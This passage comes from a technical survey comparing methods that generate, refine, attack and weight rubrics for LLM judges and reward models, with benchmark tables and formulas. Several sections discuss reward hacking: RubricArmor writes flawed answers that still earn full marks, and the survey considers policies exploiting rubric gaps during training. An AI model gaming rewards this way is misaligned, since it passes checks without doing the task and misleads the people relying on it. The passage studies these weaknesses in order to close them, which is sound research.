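| Inverse Constitutional AI | 2.8 | 63% | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3% | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20 | 58% | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after checking preferences | 20 | 34% | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |

An applicability of 3% means that, on average, only 0.6 of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applied to a prompt, so at least 40% of prompts had no applicable criterion. This is hard to reconcile with the published headings, since almost any prompt calls for clarity and accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' own analysis, even the narrowest heading helped the judge separate the responses in 71.91% of test cases.

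The two measures differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Roy and colleagues describe the Auto-Rubric criteria in their audit as "prompt-locked", so their run apparently produced criteria much more specific than the published rubrics. They may have tested the selected criteria without the final grouping into headings. In that case, the 3% would count against the criteria that the coding rate selects, and the breadth of the general headings would come from the model that wrote them.

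Auto-Rubric still had the highest judge accuracy in the audit, probably because criteria that rarely apply leave the judge to rely on its own knowledge. In one of the six combinations of judge and prompt format, the same judge without a rubric tied with Auto-Rubric at 70.5%. Roy and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low attack rate, which is that an attacker can't consistently exploit criteria that apply to so few prompts.

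The audit also compares variety with validity more directly. For their first version, Roy and colleagues chose criteria that recurred often across pairs and whose embeddings differed from one another. Some of these, such as brevity, separated many pairs of responses but favoured the human choice only about half the time. For the second version, they scored both responses in many pairs and kept the criteria on which the preferred response usually did better. This check raised judge accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

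Compressing criteria into a short rubric seems to leave out the rare ones. On UltraFeedback, Roy and colleagues merged criteria only if no response could do well on one and badly on the other. This reduced the candidate pool from 3,151 criteria to 711, only 40 of which combined ten or more of the originals. Further merging might have reduced the 711, but the pool appears to consist of a few common standards and many rare ones. A short rubric can cover the common standards. Whether the rare ones matter depends on the prompts, and an average accuracy score mostly hides their effect.

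### Keeping a separate rubric for each prompt

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also extracts criteria from preference pairs, but it keeps a separate rubric for each prompt and so doesn't need to compress a shared pool. Its generator model receives a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, or a longer ranked list. It writes hard rules, which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and principles, which describe the qualities that made one response better. The same model then judges the responses with the rubric. If its verdict contradicts the preference label, the method discards the rubric instead of revising it.

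Liu, Xu and colleagues use the remaining rubrics to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that judges with it. New prompts therefore don't need a preference pair. Across judging benchmarks, the trained models averaged 70.1%, against 57.7% for Qwen3-8B doing both tasks without this training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better rubrics, because the judge was also trained.

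This filter tests agreement with the label but does not prevent redundant criteria. One prompt was for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, with strong imagery and creative language. The trained generator's rubric has a hard rule on imagery and creative language, and separate principles on sensory-rich language and original expressions. A weighted sum would count nearly the same quality three times. The overlap does less harm here because the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict. The judge correctly rejected a response that broke the paragraph limit, though two other judge models preferred it.

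Both groups also used their judges to train a policy. Following *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks, before and after adjusting for style or length. The baseline results come from the checklist paper.

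| Source of preference labels | Arena-Hard | Style-adjusted | AlpacaEval | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Checklists | 54.6% | 48.4% | 36.2% | 37.1% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| OpenRubrics | 52.9% | 53.1% | 47.0% | 41.3% |
| Auto-Rubric | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

The rubric-based judges look best on Arena-Hard after the style adjustment, which lowered the score of the policy trained with Skywork by 4.8 points and raised the score of the one trained with Auto-Rubric by 2.8. Xie and colleagues credit their criteria on clarity and conciseness, which is plausible, but they did not train a policy without those criteria to test this.

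Small differences between rows are unreliable because the results come from separate papers. When Liu, Xu and colleagues re-ran the checklist-trained policy on InFoBench, it scored 81.5% rather than the published 84.1%. Auto-Rubric's 8.6-point lead over checklists on style-adjusted Arena-Hard is probably real, but its 0.7-point lead over Skywork on length-adjusted AlpacaEval could easily be noise.

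These experiments also don't show how well the rubrics would work as rewards in GRPO. Both judges compare responses with each other, which is enough for DPO, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for every rollout. DPO also trained on pairs that the judge had already labelled, so the policy could not generate new responses during training and learn which ones the judge wrongly accepts. Liu, Xu and colleagues list such online training as a question for future work.

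## Splitting, filtering and attacking criteria before training

Most training prompts have no preference label or reference answer, so developers need another way to check whether a criterion is good. One way is to try it on sample responses. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) introduced Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which finds criteria that too many samples meet and splits them into narrower ones. Later methods generate deliberately flawed responses to test whether grading with the rubric exposes the flaws.

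### From one broad criterion to three narrow ones

RRD starts with a prompt and eight sample responses. In the judging experiments, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four each. The rubric generator uses the prompt and responses to draft a list of criteria, and a judge marks every response against every criterion. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad. The generator then takes that criterion, the responses and the rest of the list, and writes exactly two narrower criteria to replace it. These go through the same test and can be split again.

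Suppose the prompt is the earlier question about testing for carbon dioxide, and the samples produce these marks:

| Criterion | Responses that meet it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a working test for carbon dioxide | 8 of 8 | split |
| Says that limewater turns milky | 6 of 8 | split again |
| Explains that calcium carbonate causes the milkiness | 2 of 8 | keep |
| Says to lead the gas into the limewater through a tube | 2 of 8 | keep |
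| Says that the milkiness fades if the gas keeps bubbling through | 1 of 8 | keep |

All eight responses got the same mark on the broad criterion, whereas each of the three that remain distinguishes one or two responses from the rest. But a new response that correctly says only that limewater turns milky meets none of the three, so it earns points only if the broader criteria stay in the rubric. RRD's overlap check treats a narrower version of an existing criterion as a duplicate, so a rubric should rarely keep both. In Shen and colleagues' published examples, most of the broad criteria are gone.

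One of these examples shows how added criteria can conflict with the prompt. The task is to write the shortest possible email selling website speed optimization to online shops. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit and a ban on unnecessary technical detail. The final rubric has 30. One still requires concise language, but the word limit is gone. Others reward an analogy, case studies, statistics, an outline of the process and the names of specific technologies, so an email that met most of the criteria could not be short.

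Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria can end up describing quirks of the samples instead of lasting differences in quality, which they call over-decomposition. To limit this problem, RRD filters the new criteria and stops once it has rejected 15 proposals.

### Filters and weights

RRD compares responses from a strong model and a weak one to find criteria that reward worse responses. If a criterion favours responses from Llama-3-8B over responses from GPT-4o, RRD discards it. This requires no human labels, but it assumes that the stronger model's response is better in every respect. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend turning the filter off there.

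A language model also checks whether a new criterion contradicts an existing one or shares at least 70% of its meaning. This check is unreliable. For example, the final rubric for an essay about monkeys has two criteria on how monkeys support biodiversity by interacting with other species. Tkachenko and colleagues tried several such checks and found that they either removed distinct criteria or left duplicates.

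Overlap matters because criteria that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often the weighted total picks the wrong response. In the simplest case, all $m$ criteria have equal weight, each leans towards the better response by an average of $\mu$, and their errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

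The last fraction is, in effect, the number of independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 criteria are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 5. The formula also assumes that every criterion tends to favor better responses, which is why RRD needs the comparison between strong and weak models.

RRD therefore gives overlapping criteria less weight. It estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criteria's marks, which doesn't require knowing which response is better, and sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Shen and colleagues call these whitened uniform weights. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two of them correlate at 0.8, and the third is independent. If the third has a weight of 1, the other two get 0.745 each, or 1.49 together instead of 2. Two nearly identical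 criteria would still get about 1.41 together, so some double counting remains. Splitting also produces many criteria that almost no response meets, and the formula as written gives these extra weight because their marks vary little.

### What the judging results measure

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which covers hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on about 10,000 human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). In each case, one model both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses. The table shows how often the model chose the better response.

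| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the prompt and samples | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Unrefined rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and on JudgeBench both judges fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may explain part of the drop. Under the paper's definition, a judge prefers a response only if its total score is strictly higher, and a short list of generic criteria can easily give two responses the same total. In the RubricBench experiments described earlier, by contrast, judges did better with rubrics they had written from the prompt than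 with none.

The largest gain from RRD is 17.7 points, for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. Showing the generator the sample responses produced 11.2 of those points, before any splitting or filtering. When GPT-4o wrote all eight samples, RRD reached only 62.3%, so most of the gain depended on Gemini's answers. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, and samples from a second strong model probably help the generator work them out, much as a reference answer would. For Llama-3.1-405B, however, rubrics from the same kind of samples did slightly worse than no rubric, so its 7.4-point gain on JudgeBench came from the later steps.

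### Training on WildChat

Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and gpt-oss-120b was the judge.

With RRD, the reward rose by 150–160% for Qwen3-4B and by 55–60% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. Each method measured the reward with its own rubrics, so these percentages are a poor guide to which policy improved more. A policy that starts at 0.8 under easy criteria can gain at most 25%, while one that starts at 0.2 under hard criteria gains 150% by reaching 0.5. Since RRD replaces easy criteria with harder ones, its percentages would tend to be larger even if all the policies improved equally.

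The outside benchmarks give a fairer comparison because they use their own grading criteria. BiGGen Bench covers general abilities such as reasoning, planning and tool use, and HealthBench-Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench. The table includes Chasing the Tail, an earlier method that refines criteria by comparing high-quality responses.

| Training reward | BiGGen, Qwen | BiGGen, Llama | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | HealthBench-Hard, Llama |
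|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.9% | 67.0% | 55.9% | 37.1% |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5% | 66.3% | 57.0% | 44.1% |
| Rubric from prompt and samples | 79.2% | 66.9% | 59.3% | 47.2% |
| Chasing the Tail | 78.6% | 67.3% | 58.7% | 47.5% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 49.3% |

RRD came first in every column, which is good evidence that the refinement helps. But its lead over unrefined rubrics generated from the prompt and samples is 2.1 to 4.2 points, much smaller than the reward curves suggest.

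### Testing each criterion with written responses

RRD judges a criterion by how the samples score on it and doesn't test whether meeting it makes a response better. Reading the criterion is a poor way to determine that. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked other models to pick the better version. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite picked the original HealthBench rubric only 15% of the time from the text alone, but 76% of the time when it compared responses that followed each version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 40% to 91%. Models apparently tend to treat an extra criterion as an improvement.

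Rubrics on Trial tests every new criterion on two pairs of responses. For the first pair, a model writes a response that meets the whole rubric, including the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only that criterion. If another model compares the two and judges the original better, the criterion seems to matter.

This test is too lenient by itself. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. The original response factorizes 21 and 27 and then shows that 29 is prime. Removing the steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the original wins even though the criterion is unnecessary.

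For the other pair, the model first writes the best response it can that fails the criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion. In this example, the model first writes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Editing the response to spread this over two steps doesn't improve it, so the comparison is a tie and the method rejects the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if the response that meets it wins both comparisons. The method starts with an empty rubric and adds or splits criteria over up to ten rounds.

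Yang, Pan and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench, giving half credit for ties. Average accuracy was 79.24%, compared with 71.07% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy fell to 74.28% when the method compared rubric texts instead of responses, and to 76.11% without the pair that starts from a response failing the criterion. Policies trained on the rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 combinations of model and metric.

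A theorem in the paper shows that the better rubric in the response comparison also leads to the better policy, assuming that training produces the starting model's distribution of responses restricted to those that meet every criterion. Real training rarely makes a policy meet every criterion, and it can shift the policy towards responses that the starting model almost never writes. In the experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the test responses, while the policies were much smaller Qwen models. The theorem is therefore more of a motivation for the comparison than a guarantee.

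### Searching for bad answers with full marks

RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Rubric Armor*, 2026) starts from a finished rubric and looks for flawed responses that would still score highly. In the paper's simplest example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks.

An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and describes the defect. The judge then grades the answer against the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a reviewer that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. This review is needed because a model searching for defects can label a valid answer defective.

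After a successful attack, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect and similar ones. RubricArmor keeps the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and another reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are intact. It runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted repair. Because most repairs make existing criteria more precise, the rubrics barely grow.

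On the same nine sets, RubricArmor averaged 77.09% accuracy, compared with 70.11% for the rubrics it started from. Writing an answer that met the rubric and making that answer deliberately bad both contributed to the gain. Accuracy was 71.69% when the model only described possible defects in its own rubric, and 72.80% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but wasn't deliberately bad.

RubricArmor's gain depends heavily on the generator. On JudgeBench, it raised accuracy by 11.5 points with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the model used in the main experiments, but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, which started at 85.4%. Part of the gain may come from the generator solving the questions better. The criteria must state the facts needed to check whether a response meets them, so each round gives the generator another chance to find the correct answer.

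### How RRD fares in other researchers' tests

Both papers also ran RRD with equal weights. The table shows average accuracy over the nine sets and accuracy on the safety part of RM-Bench. RubricArmor used Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to generate rubrics, and Rubrics on Trial used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Rubric | Average, Gemini | Safety, Gemini | Average, DeepSeek | Safety, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
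| Directly from the prompt | 70.11% | 89.91% | 71.07% | 86.09% |
| RRD, equal weights | 72.11% | 80.91% | 71.55% | 76.37% |
| Chasing the Tail | 73.97% | 88.38% | 76.01% | 87.02% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% | 91.58% | – | – |
| Rubrics on Trial | – | – | 79.24% | 89.64% |

RRD's advantage over direct generation shrank to 2.0 and 0.5 points, and Chasing the Tail scored higher than RRD. RRD did well on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but lost about 9 points on safety and did worse on chat. These losses matter because RRD is meant for open-ended tasks. The safety result fits Shen and colleagues' warning about refusals, since splitting criteria rewards detail and the best answer to a dangerous request may contain very little. Researchers with a competing method ran these tests, and they left out the whitened weights that gave RRD its best results.

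Directly generated rubrics also did much less harm here than in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They scored above 50% on every part of JudgeBench when ties received half credit, which supports the idea that ties lowered the earlier results.

The table doesn't show whether RubricArmor or Rubrics on Trial is better, because the generators differ. Even with the same generator, the baselines don't match. Rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote directly from the prompt scored 83.47% on JudgeBench in RubricArmor, but no more than 75.56% on any part of it in Rubrics on Trial. A detail such as the wording of the initial instructions can apparently affect scores as much as the refinement does.

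### Probing for omissions and pruning easy passes

Rubricon, from Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, combines attacks with a version of RRD's comparison between strong and weak models. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one whose criteria favour GPT-5.1's responses over Llama-3.1-8B's by the widest average margin.

It then adds missing criteria in four steps. First, it takes useful ones from the four rejected drafts, then checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the prompt. Next, it generates deliberately weak responses, has a reviewer list their defects, and adds criteria for any the rubric misses. Finally, a model writes a response that meets the whole rubric, and a reviewer who sees only the prompt and response looks for what is still missing.

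Rubricon then removes a criterion if the weak model meets it over 10 percentage points more often than the strong one, or if a language model judges that an evasive or weak answer could meet it. Rubricon runs this cycle of adding and pruning twice.

Rubricon's rankings of responses had an average correlation of 0.428 with expert rubrics' rankings across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the best of the other methods. In the first cycle, the two steps that didn't use new responses did not improve the correlation, which went from 0.364 to 0.362. Weak responses raised it to 0.388, the search for omissions to 0.395, and pruning to 0.408. On RubricBench, Rubricon's accuracy of 59.8% was too close to RRD's 58.7% to show which method was better.

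In one HealthBench prompt, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and has severe throat swelling and trouble breathing, and the user asks whether to use over-the-counter medicine. The criteria that Rubricon removed included one against reassuring the user that they can manage the situation at home. Even an answer that avoided the question would meet that criterion. After pruning, the correlation with the physicians' rubric for this prompt rose from 0.420 to 0.925. Pruning improves the ranking of existing responses partly by removing criteria against mistakes that none of them make. But false reassurance would be dangerous here, and without the criterion, a policy that started to offer it would lose fewer points.

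Tkachenko and colleagues compared Rubricon directly with RRD by training Qwen3.5-9B with each method on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. They then graded the trained policies on 500 other prompts, using the physicians' criteria. The policy trained with Rubricon scored 0.739 and the one trained with RRD scored 0.708, a difference of 0.031 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043). The starting model scored about 0.61, so RRD produced most of the improvement that Rubricon did.

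Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge in both training and this test, but the difference was similar when GPT-5 mini (0.027) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.035) graded the same responses. The interval reflects variation between prompts, not between training runs, so the difference could change somewhat if the experiment were repeated.

### A stable reward against today's attacks

Refining the rubrics before training keeps the reward on the same scale throughout. The developer does this work only once, can reuse the rubrics for several policies, and can have experts read them before they influence a policy. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend this expert review in every case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues add that methods which revise rubrics during training respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown, whereas attacking the rubrics beforehand can close a gap before the policy exploits it. They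 present the two approaches as complementary.

The weakness is that the attacker isn't the policy. In RubricArmor, one model attacks, reviews and repairs the rubrics, so a mistake it can't recognize can survive every round. When attacks stop succeeding, it means only that this model found no more that worked within its limit. The policy in the RubricArmor experiments trains on 2,000 prompts with 8 rollouts each over 3 passes, for a total of 48,000 rollouts. That is only 24 per prompt, but a trick that earns points on one prompt can spread to all the others, whereas the attacker works on each rubric separately.

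Rubricon's evaluation partly addresses this problem, because some of the responses came from newer and stronger models than the one that wrote the rubrics. But nobody had trained those models to score well on these rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that their trained policies kept their lead after adjustments for length and style, and also improved on HealthBench-Hard, which they describe as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. A more direct test would be to have the reviewer check full-mark rollouts from late in training for serious defects, as it does with the attacker's answers.

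## How many criteria a rubric needs

A short rubric can leave out something important, but a long one can cause other problems. If the judge marks each criterion separately, every added criterion requires another call per rollout. If criteria overlap, the reward counts the same quality twice. If the judge reads the whole rubric at once, a long list might distract it from what matters. Evidence about one of these problems often has no bearing on the others.

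*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, is the most detailed work on judging cost. It introduces Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which changes how marks are converted into a reward and uses the same calculation to choose which criteria to judge.

### Marks as evidence of quality

Some exam questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Item response theory, a branch of statistics used in testing, describes each question with a number for each of these properties. RRT applies it to criteria. It assumes that rollout $i$ has a single underlying quality $z_i$, and it gives criterion $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability that the rollout meets the criterion is

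$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A rollout whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Higher discrimination makes the probability rise more steeply around that point.

The reward is the quality that best explains all the rollout's marks. With $e_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a criterion met (or a fault avoided) and 0 otherwise, RRT finds the value of $z_i$ that maximizes

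$$\sum_j \big[e_{ij}\ln P_{ij} + (1-e_{ij})\ln(1-P_{ij})\big] - \frac{z_i^2}{2}$$

The last term reflects a starting assumption that qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It pulls each estimate towards the average, so a rollout that meets every criterion doesn't get an infinite reward.

Suppose the limewater rubric had only two criteria, worth equal points and each with a discrimination of 1. Naming limewater has a difficulty of 0, so an average response meets that criterion half the time. Explaining the role of calcium carbonate has a difficulty of 2, so an average response meets that one about 2% of the time.

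| Criteria met | Share of points | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.52 |
| Limewater only | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Calcium carbonate only | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1 | 1.39 |

A weighted sum gives the middle two responses the same reward. RRT gives a higher reward to the one that met the harder criterion, because that mark is more surprising and so shifts the estimate further. But if the difficulties were −2 and 0, the response that met only the easier criterion would get the higher reward, because failing something that almost every response gets right would be more surprising.

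This calculation does not use the rubric's own weights, so a warning about a dangerous dose could have little influence if responses that include it are no better on the other criteria. The assumption of a single quality also fails when criteria conflict, as brevity and detail do. The paper limits its claims to rubrics whose criteria all measure the same quality.

It is also unclear how much better RRT measures quality than a plain average of the marks. The researchers hid one mark at a time and predicted it from the rollout's other marks. Given one rollout that met the hidden criterion and one that didn't, both methods ranked them correctly 65.8% of the time. RRT did better when the test also mixed different criteria together (79.5% against 69.3%), because it can estimate which criteria are hard. But GRPO compares rollouts that face the same criteria, so the first result is more relevant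 to training.

### Refitting the model during training

A small neural network estimates each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so RRT can handle new rubrics. The researchers first fit the network to marks on the training prompts. The difficulties then change as the policy improves. For example, once most rollouts name limewater, the criterion for naming it should count as easier.

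RRT therefore updates the network after every training step. It first holds the difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimates each rollout's quality, which also serves as the reward. It then holds the qualities fixed and adjusts the network slightly to make the observed marks more probable. A penalty keeps the discriminations close to 1. This alternation is a form of expectation maximization, a standard way to estimate two sets of unknowns that depend on each other.

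The updates helped a little, raising the correlation between predicted pass rates and those at the next training step from 57.9% to 59.6% on medical and science prompts. The network's estimates are rough, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty of 38% to 48% across four datasets.

### Choosing which criteria to judge

The same model can estimate how useful a mark will be before the judge gives it. The measure is Fisher information, which describes how much a mark is expected to reveal about small differences in quality:

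$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,(1-\Phi(u))}, \qquad u = a_j(z-b_j)$$

Here $\phi$ is the normal density, or bell curve. The information is highest when quality equals difficulty and falls towards zero on either side, because a criterion that nearly every rollout meets or fails reveals little about their quality. In the example, the limewater criterion has an information value of 0.64 for rollouts of average quality, and the calcium carbonate criterion has 0.13. At a quality of 1, both values are 0.44. Above that, the harder calcium carbonate criterion is more useful.

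Static Fisher selection ranks the criteria once, by their Fisher information at average quality. Adaptive selection scores the whole group of rollouts on one criterion, updates each rollout's estimated quality, and then picks the criterion with the most information at the new estimates.

The researchers measured how many criteria each method could leave unjudged while its advantages still had an average correlation of 95% with those from the full rubric. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

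| Selection method | Unjudged, before training | Unjudged, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Highest discrimination | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Static Fisher | 19.6% | 19.3% |
| Adaptive Fisher | 18.5% | 21.0% |

Static selection skipped about twice as many criteria as random selection, and the more complicated adaptive selection improved little on that. Selecting by discrimination alone was only slightly better than random selection, so most of the benefit came from choosing criteria of the right difficulty.

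These savings look small given how much judging is redundant. Between 52% and 80% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, got the same mark for every rollout in a group. But it is hard to predict which criteria these will be without having the judge mark them first.

### What training gained

To test the effect on training, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Two of the four datasets had automatically generated medical and science rubrics. The other two had Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics and the expert rubrics from RubricBench. The table shows the average share of available points each policy earned on held-out prompts.

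| Training reward | Criteria judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 70.0% |
| Weighted sum | all | 73.8% |
| Weighted sum | random half | 71.4% |
| RRT, network fixed | all | 75.2% |
| RRT, network fixed | 80%, adaptive Fisher | 74.9% |
| RRT, network fixed | half, adaptive Fisher | 73.9% |
| RRT, network fixed | random half | 73.2% |
| RRT, network updated | all | 75.5% |

When every criterion was judged, RRT beat the weighted sum by 1.7 points. That lead did not carry over to other policies. RRT's share of criteria met was 0.2 points below the weighted sum's with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 above it with Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run, so the 1.7 points could be partly luck. Response length differed more consistently, with RRT's policies giving shorter median responses than the weighted sum's in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset.

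The paper emphasizes that RRT with half the criteria matched the weighted sum with all of them. But it scored 1.3 points lower than RRT with all the criteria, losing about a quarter of the 5.2 points that full RRT had gained over the starting model. Choosing the half by Fisher selection beat choosing it at random by only 0.7 points. With 80% of the criteria, RRT scored almost as well as with all of them.

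When every criterion was judged, a training step on the medical data took about 7,700 judge calls for 256 rollouts, or roughly 30 criteria per rollout. Judging half of the criteria cut the calls by 49% on the medical and science data, and the total time per step by 24% to 29%. A developer can therefore save time by keeping a long rubric but judging only part of it at each step.

None of this shows whether long rubrics confuse judges, because GPT-5.5 saw one criterion per call.

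### Overlap and repetition

RRT also assumes that, once a rollout's quality is known, its marks on different criteria are independent, so it counts two versions of the same requirement as separate evidence. To check the assumption, the researchers looked for pairs of criteria whose marks agreed more than the estimated quality could explain. Among pairs with very similar wording, 18.5% did, compared with 11.2% in simulated data where the assumption held. Among pairs with the least similar wording, the rate was 3.7% in both the real and simulated data. Double counting is therefore a problem mostly among similarly worded criteria, which makes it easier to fix.

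Fisher selection can keep near-duplicate criteria. A near-duplicate has almost the same difficulty and discrimination as the original, so it still scores as informative after the judge has marked the original. Auto-Rubric's coding rate penalizes repetition but doesn't account for how useful a criterion is.

Removing repeats can also discard information, because a requirement that a generator keeps producing from different starting points may be important. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this idea on due diligence, the checks a company makes before a deal. For each task, their generator read the instructions and searched 5 to 17 source documents in several ways, such as by contract clause or by following a company's name across documents. It produced 336 to 478 criteria for each of the four test tasks, while the experts' rubrics had 58 to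 73.

They ranked each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, so the most repeated requirements came first. For comparison, they built a second ranking using the expert rubric, each time choosing the candidate that covered the most expert criteria still missing. The table shows the share of expert criteria that each selection covered.

| Criteria kept | Ranked by repetition | Ranked with the expert rubric in view |
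|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The full pools covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but coverage fell to 34.9% when only 60 generated criteria were kept. The generator's omissions therefore account for 12.4 points of the missing coverage, and poor selection accounts for the other 52.7. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that ranking, not generation, limits automatic rubrics. That is clearly true of their system, but its ranking puts near-duplicates next to each other at the top, which is a poor way to fill a short list. They didn't try a method that rewards variety, such as the coding rate, and no real method could match a ranking built from the experts' own criteria.

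Repetition was still a useful sign of relevance. Dropping the least repeated 30% of candidate criteria improved the balance between covering the experts' criteria and avoiding irrelevant ones, whereas asking a language model to prune the pool worsened that balance. A sensible compromise might be to keep one copy of each requirement and give it more weight if it recurred often, though the paper doesn't test this.

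The evidence is limited because the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the criteria and matched them to the experts', and no human checked its work. The experiment also measured only coverage, so it doesn't show whether the missing criteria would have changed any judgment or reward.

The right rubric length depends heavily on the task. Thirty criteria chosen with the expert rubric in view covered most of what the experts wanted from a due diligence memo, while RubricBench's experts needed only 2 to 10 for a typical prompt.

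### Whether long rubrics confuse the judge

A common argument for short rubrics is that extra criteria mislead the judge. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CDRRM* about existing datasets, where most rubrics have at least seven criteria. To test it, they randomly removed one to three criteria from each training rubric and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics, and 95.70%, 95.23% and 95.37% in three versions with criteria removed.

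They take this as proof of redundancy, and many of the criteria probably were redundant. But if the extra criteria had been confusing the model, removing them should have helped, yet the best result was only 0.05 points higher. The test was also easy, because most rubrics still had at least four criteria and the reward model could see both responses. It may have learned to choose between them without much help from the rubric. Testing a version with no criteria would have shown how much the rubrics contributed.

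The main CDRRM method analyses both responses, quoting evidence from each, and then writes a short rubric about how they differ. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, these rubrics gave an average accuracy of 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 79.0% for rubrics written in a single step and 76.4% for no rubric. In one example, the worse response is a company summary that breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric has two rules, one requiring a complete summary and one forbidding headings and bullet points that the user didn't ask for.

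Those rules are enough for that comparison, but they would work poorly for training. They don't check whether the summary is accurate, so a policy could make up facts about the company and still get full marks. A training rubric has to cover whatever the policy might write, not just the differences between two known responses.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which adapts Auto-Rubric to judging generated and edited images, found that accuracy rose consistently with the number of criteria. The judge read the whole rubric at once to choose between two images, which is the situation where a long list should do the most harm. This is evidence for longer rubrics, but each added criterion could cover a new aspect of quality, so it doesn't show that repeating criteria is harmless.

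The content of the criteria probably matters more than their number. A judge in RubricBench judged better with two expert criteria than with its own complete rubric, and Rubricon improved its rubrics both by adding some criteria and by removing others.

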